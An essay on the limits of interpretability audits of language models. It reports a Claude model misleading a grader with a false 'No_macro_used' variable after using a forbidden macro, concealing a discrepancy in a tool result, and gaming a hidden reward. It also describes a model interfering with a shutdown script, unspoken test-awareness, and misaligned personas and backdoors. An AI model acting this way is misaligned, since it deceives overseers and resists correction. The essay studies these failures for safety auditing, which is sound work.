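Google's Gemma 4 chat models have a more disruptive fault. When asked for a long factual list, such as every episode of a television series or the 151 original Pokémon, they may start repeating the same entry. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that this happens in up to 95% of attempts and persists when the request is reworded. The researchers ablated layers to narrow the search, estimated the influence of individual neurons, and confirmed the strongest candidates by generating full replies. They traced the loops to a small set of MLP neurons, or to a few experts in the mixture-of-experts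 version, and suppressed these by editing the weights.

The paper answers yes to the question in its title, but adds that the method probably can't fix such loops in general. This is still a good use of neuron inspection, because rewording the prompt and most changes to how the model picks words had failed, and inspection gave the researchers specific neurons to edit. But they knew exactly which failure to look for and could check each edit by asking the model for another list.

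### Persona features

Some failures are harder to define beforehand. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can lead to wider misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. This is a borderline case of an unplanted flaw, because researchers chose the narrow training but did not expect its wider effects.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning. They found several that represent a "misaligned persona", a character that gives harmful answers. One of them, a toxic persona feature, had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. They report that this feature can also be used to predict whether a model will become misaligned.

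Other researchers had discovered emergent misalignment by talking to a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o before anyone found the feature. Once the feature was known, researchers could use it to look for the problem in later models, as well as to explain the original failure. It would give an early warning only if its activation rose before a behavioural test detected anything. If asking the model 50 questions reveals the problem just as soon, checking the feature saves little.

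Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and personas used to bypass safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to nearly normal.

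This is strong evidence that the feature changes the output, the second of the three claims behind a prediction. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A base model could therefore contain such a feature before any bad fine-tuning. An inspector who found it there couldn't conclude that the model was misaligned, for the same reason that Claude's "treacherous turns" feature wasn't evidence that Claude was plotting.

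Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples, so this kind of repair may not require inspection.

### Turning a whole activation into text

Anthropic has used a different approach to check models before release. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes the whole residual stream at one token, instead of labelling a neuron or feature and recording when it is active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under inspection. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

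*h* → text → *ĥ*

Training reduces the error |*h* − *ĥ*|². The idea is that the text must contain real information about the activation, or the reconstructor couldn't rebuild it. The researchers score the result by the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − (average error of the NLA / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the share of error removed is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

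This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Some early runs without initial training on readable text produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the descriptions readable. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the descriptions don't seem to depend on a code hidden in the wording.

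NLA explanations contain many false statements. On a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several tokens. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because nobody has ground truth for claims about what the model is thinking.

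NLAs also take a lot of compute. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Running it on every token of a long conversation would be impractical.

### Audits of Claude before release

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The cause wasn't obvious from the replies. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only apparent clue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language.

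They suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A search of the data found matching examples. This is the clearest practical success in the audit because it gave the developers a source of the problem to correct. Only suppressing a "Russian" neuron would have left the faulty data in place for the other languages.

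Automated behavioural testing also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a surprising tool result and didn't tell the user. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how learned features affect an answer. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active on the original question had more influence than a feature for the tool's "92". The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

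In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros, which are short commands that run a stored set of instructions. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model hadn't written down. Someone reading the code could have caught the false statement but would have had to guess why it was there.

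A simpler experiment on Opus 4.6 supports the idea that NLAs can detect such reasoning. The researchers asked for an odd number, but included a note in the instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took NLA descriptions that referred to the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the difference between the two reconstructed activations to steer the model. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering it in a random direction did.

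### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The most important finding is that a model may suspect it is in a safety test without writing so, which developers would miss if they checked only its written reasoning. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It chose not to, and in one run its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions of that run included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

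Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model's replies on 16 evaluations. They chose 50 random tokens from each reply, obtained a description for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of replies had at least one such description. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

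| Where the model was working | Replies in which the NLA indicated awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding conversations | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

The two internal conversations were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions weren't exactly wrong.

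Nobody can observe directly whether Claude suspects a test, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the measure moved as expected. Steering the model towards test-awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. In the experiment that rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

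These results suggest fairly convincingly that the NLA detects something related to suspicion, but the percentages are hard to interpret. A reply counts if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of doing so, about 26% of replies would count. The percentages can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it in words, because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the short passage where Claude discussed the test.

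The finding means that a good result on one of these evaluations is weaker evidence about real use than it appears, though it doesn't show that Claude would have behaved worse if it hadn't been suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include the check in future pre-release audits.

An NLA can be used without first picking out a relevant feature, which Anthropic's earlier comparison of versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 required. Anthropic reports that in the auditing game with a planted objective, an AI agent with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

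That is still a low success rate, and the NLA didn't help the agent find many more of the model's odd behaviours. It mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already seen, such as adding chocolate to recipes, with the reason for it. OpenAI's persona study is the closest counterpart from another large developer, but it examined models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned, not a product awaiting release.

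### How often inspection came first

The table includes three cases from earlier in the discussion, because nobody planted those flaws either.

| Flaw | What researchers inspected | What revealed it first | Confirmed on other inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's associations with terrorism and immigration | neurons | inspection | yes, though not traced to those neurons |
| Skin-cancer classifier's use of plasters and red skin | neurons | earlier studies had reported such cues | partly, with an artificial red tint |
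| 630 shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers | neurons | inspection | partly, with noise on existing pictures |
| 322 shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers | combinations of neurons | inspection | yes, with new photographs for 100 of them |
| Graffiti and bird feeders, found automatically | learned features | earlier inspection | already confirmed |
| Hazardous knowledge left in "unlearned" models | neurons | inspection | indirectly, from how the models hide it |
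| 9.11 ranked above 9.8 | neurons, attention heads | behaviour | repaired the known error |
| Repetition loops in Gemma 4 | neurons | behaviour | yes, with full replies |
| Emergent misalignment | learned features | behaviour | yes, in four other models |
| Replies in the wrong language | whole activations | behaviour | yes, in five conversations and the training data |
| Misreported tool results | whole activations | behaviour | supported by an attribution graph |
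| Reasoning about a grader | whole activations | inspection | partly, in a simpler task |
| Unspoken test-awareness | whole activations | inspection | yes, by changing the conditions |

In six of the 13 cases, inspection revealed the problem before people noticed it another way, although the two large ImageNet searches overlap. In the eight language-model cases, people had already noticed every failure that was plain from the replies before anyone looked inside the model. Inspection revealed three things that the replies didn't show: hidden knowledge, unspoken reasoning about a grader and unspoken suspicion of a test. Only the hidden knowledge was found by inspecting neurons.

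The six don't show how often inspection succeeds, because researchers are less likely to publish an inspection that found nothing. The table also leaves out the many flaws that ordinary testing revealed but nobody traced to a cause inside the model.

### Whether cheaper methods would have worked

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the returns from the field have been "roughly nonexistent". It cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, the team found components involved in one task, but those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay also argues more generally that a short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system fails dangerously.

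The ImageNet shortcuts are good evidence against the claim that inspection brings no returns. One person working for about 13 hours, with a second person checking the results, found hundreds of suspected faults, and photographs from outside the dataset confirmed many of them. But this doesn't prove that inspection was necessary. A tester could have run the classifiers on millions of unlabelled photographs and looked at the ones they most confidently labelled "hummingbird", which would probably have revealed the feeders too.

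Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for shortcuts without labelling any units. They divide a picture into 196 patches, remove one at a time and record how much the classifier's confidence falls. They then compare the average fall for patches outside the box drawn around the object with the average for patches inside it. If removing an outside patch lowers confidence by 0.03 on average and an inside patch by 0.01, the ratio is 3, which suggests a shortcut. Common sources of shortcuts they found in ImageNet included watermarks and background artefacts.

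This method needs a box around the object and 197 runs of the classifier for each picture, but nobody has to interpret a neuron. It should work well for a small watermark but may do worse on the water behind a drake, because removing one patch leaves plenty of water in the picture. An auditor could sensibly use it alongside inspection, since neither method covers all the likely shortcuts.

Heat maps have also found serious shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recount that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and that a pneumonia detector relied on markers from particular hospitals. Sorting such cases automatically is still difficult. In Delzer and Bender's own experiments, a tool that groups similar heat maps struggled with complex cues and when very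 few pictures lacked the shortcut.

On seven evaluations, the NLA found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, but the simpler method of reading what Claude wrote revealed none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might also work. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons, but only a direct comparison of the two methods would show how much the NLA adds.

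The critics are largely right about finding new failures in language models, because no case in the table shows that inspection was the only practical method. They are less convincing about diagnosis. Behavioural testing could show that Claude was answering in Russian, but the NLA pointed the researchers towards the faulty training data.

AI Frontiers still favours looking inside models, but by studying patterns across many neurons rather than tracing individual components. The two best-confirmed discoveries in the table fit that advice. The ImageNet shortcuts confirmed on new photographs were found by studying combinations of neurons, and the evidence of test-awareness came from whole activations.

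## What may be concluded when inspection finds nothing

Inspection may find nothing because the model is sound or because the inspectors missed its flaws. A clean result therefore makes a problem less likely but can't rule one out. How much less likely depends mainly on the method's recall, the share of real flaws it detects.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone inspects the model, that it has a serious problem. The recall *r* is the chance that the inspection raises an alarm about a model that has one, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the chance that it raises an alarm about a sound model. The probability of a problem after a clean result is:

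*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the model has a problem and the inspection misses it. The bottom adds the chance that the model is sound and passes. If *p* and *f* are both 10%, then out of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious problem and 900 are sound:

| Recall | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a problem after a clean result |
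|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 810 | about 3% |
| 30% | 70 | 810 | about 8% |

With a recall of 30%, the inspection barely changes the risk. If recall were 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the risk would stay at 10%, because flawed and sound models would be equally likely to pass. Reducing the risk to 1% would require a recall of about 92%.

Some inspection tools may be close to useless for ruling out flaws. The commentary in AI Frontiers mentions a 2020 paper in which heat maps of image classifiers' decisions barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. If a tool gives nearly the same output for a trained network and a partly randomized one, it is unlikely to separate a flawed model from a sound one.

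"Clean" has to mean that no flagged unit survived the follow-up tests, since a search of several hundred thousand labels will always flag some units as suspicious. *r* and *f* therefore have to describe the whole procedure, including the follow-up tests. If the search finds 80% of problems and the follow-up tests confirm 90% of those, the recall is 72%.

People will disagree about *p*, but they can still agree on how much a clean result should change the odds of a problem. It multiplies them by (1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*), which is 0.28 in the first row of the table and 0.78 in the second. With the higher recall, someone who thought a problem was 50% likely before the inspection should lower that to about 22%, and someone who started at 1% should end at about 0.3%.

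### Why nobody knows the recall

Nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws, so researchers can measure recall only on flaws they have planted. The result depends heavily on how they plant them, as it did in AuditBench.

Even recall measured on planted problems is usually imprecise. An inspector who finds 9 of 12 planted problems has a measured recall of 75%, but the true value could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. With *p* and *f* at 10%, the risk after a clean result could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.6%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether natural problems are harder to find than planted ones.

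Two teams working independently could roughly estimate how many real flaws inspection misses, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that its recall is 50% and that there are 20 flaws in total. The true recall is probably lower and the total higher, because flaws that are easy for one team to find are likely to be easy for the other. If both teams inspect only MLP neurons, the estimate won't include flaws in the attention heads.

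Recall also depends on how often the problem is active. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on the context. Suppose an inspector examines activations from 500 conversations and has a 10% chance of noticing the problem in each conversation where it is active. If it is active in 20% of conversations, the inspector will almost certainly notice it. If it is active in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of noticing it is about 0.5%. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence against the frequent problem but almost no evidence against the rare one.

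### How an inspection misses a problem

Inspection may find nothing because the harmful behaviour is spread across many neurons. Suppose that 200 neurons each add 0.02 to the score of a slur. Together they add 4, which makes the word about 55 times as likely before rescaling, but ablating any one of them makes it only 2% less likely. An auditor testing neurons one at a time would probably dismiss them all. Larger models need more neurons for each token, as inneratom-ai found, so this problem may be worse in them. The behaviour may also have no unit of its own to label, like CLIP's knowledge of San Francisco.

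Follow-up tests can also wrongly clear a unit that the search has found. Lee and colleagues note that the same intervention on a learned feature often has different effects on similar inputs. An auditor who happened to test only inputs where the intervention had no effect would dismiss a harmful feature.

Some units never respond during the inspection because the corpus doesn't contain the text that activates them. If a backdoor's trigger occurs once in 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a corpus of 10 billion tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it. A unit that does respond may get a label too broad to raise suspicion. The label "discussions of immigration" could apply to a neuron that helps the model recall visa rules or to one that makes it describe immigrants as criminals.

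Harm can also come from individually harmless units. A model might have one unit for street signs, another for school uniforms and a third for times of day, and combine them to work out where a child in a photograph will be on Monday morning. Nanda says in the discussion under his post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that even 99.9% understanding might consist of a very long list of rules of thumb, and that he doesn't know what could emerge from combining many things that make sense separately. A commenter adds that harmful behaviour needn't involve malice. An AI system might confine people for their own good, and a search for units about killing humans would find nothing.

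Sometimes a failure is caused by the model's instructions, which a list of its neurons would not include. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda describes a model that interfered with a script meant to shut it down while it was working through ten maths problems. The model wrote in its reasoning that being shut down would stop it finishing the task. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, the resistance fell to zero. The weights were the same throughout, and the trouble came from ambiguous instructions.

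Long tasks add to this difficulty, since labels based on short excerpts can't show what a neuron does several hours into a programming job. Anthropic has investigated incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey reports that such investigations often depend on finding out which features of the context drove the model's decisions.

Finally, the developer may change the model after the inspection. A commenter on Nanda's post worries that if models keep learning in use, any interpretation will quickly go out of date. Nanda replies that he would expect this only if the later training used a sizeable fraction of the total training compute, and that developers could then repeat steps such as training an SAE. His answer is reassuring about the labels, but much less training can change a model's behaviour. In AuditBench, 6,000 conversations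 were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A clean result therefore no longer applies after any further training, even if every label is still correct. An easy way to begin the next inspection would be to compare each neuron with the same neuron in the inspected version, as Shone and Dunlap did with fine-tuned models.

### The choice of text

In November 2026, testingthewaters argued that the choice of prompts and documents determines how difficult interpretability appears. Researchers turned to mechanistic interpretability partly because models behave in new and unexpected ways, and they hoped to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen in use. Successfully explaining neurons on familiar text is weak evidence that the method can anticipate such problems.

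An average score can easily hide poor accuracy on unusual passages. Suppose a set of labels predicts activations correctly on 95% of ordinary passages but only 50% of unusual ones. If one passage in a thousand is unusual, the overall accuracy still rounds to 95%. An attacker trying to get around the model's safety training will work almost entirely with the unusual passages.

One proposed test uses patterns that can't have been in the training data. The inspector invents a small world with random rules and hidden states, gives the model a list of recent observations, and asks it to predict the next one. The model has to learn the rules from the prompt, so the inspector can see whether the labels still explain its activations when the task is new.

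Tigges and colleagues' work at Goodfire partly overcomes the limits of a corpus, because they also tested their descriptions on newly written text. But any test that starts from a neuron's description may miss an unrelated input that also activates the neuron.

Inspection may still work on unusual text, but a score on ordinary text can't show whether it does. An auditor should measure recall separately for each kind of input that the release report will cover, using planted problems that appear only on that kind of input.

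### Whether inspection can become reliable

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the most ambitious target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that the company aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to an MRI scan and bet strongly that the field would achieve it within 5 to 10 years.

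The best argument for inspecting neurons is that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares testing a model's behaviour with asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. A deceptive model could pass every behavioural test by behaving as its testers want. Recent models have made this worry more serious. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and mentions OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

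With 2027 less than a month away, no published result shows that inspection detects most natural problems, and nobody could show it, because there is no way to measure recall on them. Anthropic's team has meanwhile moved from trying to understand whole networks to monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The original plan was far from complete when Amodei wrote his essay. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the list covered at most about 3% of them.

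Even meeting the target might not be enough. If "most" meant a recall of 51%, a clean result would reduce a 10% risk only to 5.7%.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable, but now rejects the idea. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but argues that supporters of interpretability hold those tests to a standard that their own methods can't meet. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doesn't expect either approach to reach that against a superintelligent system without a major breakthrough. He would combine many imperfect methods that make different errors.

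The benefit of combining methods depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose behavioural testing has a recall of 60%, inspection has a recall of 30%, and each has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Passing the behavioural tests alone reduces a 10% risk to 4.7%. Passing the inspection as well reduces it to 3.7% if the two methods' errors are independent. If the inspection catches only problems that the tests already catch, passing it adds no reassurance.

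Looking inside a model can also correct a misleading result from a behavioural test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so this result did not show that it was safe. When researchers steered the model to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, which may still be too low because the steering was only partly effective.

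A commenter on Nanda's post suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replies that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. A third argues that inspectors don't need to rule out every deceptive mechanism, only to know whether the general level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. That could work for a pervasive tendency to deceive, but not for a backdoor that is almost never active.

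Nanda acknowledges that he could be wrong, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He mentions that they could inspect every learned feature in detail. Agents have already begun some of this work by labeling neurons and running experiments on them. But inspecting every unit wouldn't catch harm that arises from a combination of units or from the setting.

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut resources for mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Their best argument is about compression. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the rare cases where the danger often lies. The same worry applies to neuron labels, since ten words for each pole of each neuron in Llama 3.1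 8B would come to about 55 megabytes, roughly 0.3% of the size of the model's weights.

Chris Potts of Stanford replies to this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. He accepts that current methods may not be good enough. A more practical reply is that an auditor can find problems without a short explanation of the whole model, as with the bird-feeder shortcut in an image classifier. But to conclude that a model is safe because inspection found nothing, an auditor must have covered the rare cases, and there the compression argument is hard to answer.

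Cammarata is much more optimistic. He thinks that most neurons have one main job, and he reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, inspectors can study the network directly, and coarse labels should be easier to fix. Even so, he counts 2 to 4% of poles as not yet understood, which would be 18,000 to 37,000 poles in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. A backdoor may need fewer than ten neurons, so an auditor could not declare the model free of backdoors. The unexplained poles aren't a reason for alarm, because a sound model would also have thousands of them.

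### What a release report can say

"We found no evidence of dangerous behaviour" is a poor sentence for a release report, because it would also be true of an auditor who had hardly looked. After a clean inspection of an invented model, an auditor might write:

> We inspected the MLP neurons of version 3.1 for links between nationality and crime, using labels based on 10 billion tokens of English web pages and chat. No flagged neuron had a measurable effect on the model's answers in our follow-up tests. The same procedure found 9 of 12 planted links of this kind and raised a false alarm on 1 of 10 sound models. We did not inspect attention heads, other languages or conversations longer than 2,000 tokens. Our findings do not apply to any later version.

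Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The sample is fairly falsifiable, since another team could prove it wrong by finding a neuron that links a nationality with crime. To make the work reproducible, the auditor should also publish the search terms and the rule for dismissing a flagged neuron. The report would be more useful still if it included a prediction, for example that changing a suspect's nationality in a prompt should change the probability of the answer "guilty" by less than one percentage point. Behavioural testers could check this prediction in an afternoon.

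The auditor should report that the clean result divides the odds of this kind of problem by about 3.6, if natural problems are as easy to find as planted ones. Readers can then apply that figure to their own starting estimate. Reporting that the model is 97% likely to be safe would be less accurate, because the 3% risk in the first table also depends on a starting estimate of 10%, which is a judgement.

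A report can also grade its conclusion in words. Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models its report covers. It supports this with four narrower claims that use only the weaker grades "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It is legitimate to combine weak evidence this way, but the result depends on how independent the evidence is. Four independent findings that each halved the odds would reduce a 10% risk to 0.7%. If they amounted to only two independent findings, the risk would be 2.7%. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

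A reader also needs to know what the auditor could see and who controlled the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They state at the outset that their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, that it made no redactions, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. An auditor of neurons should also state who supplied the weights, activations and exemplars, because someone could have tampered with them.
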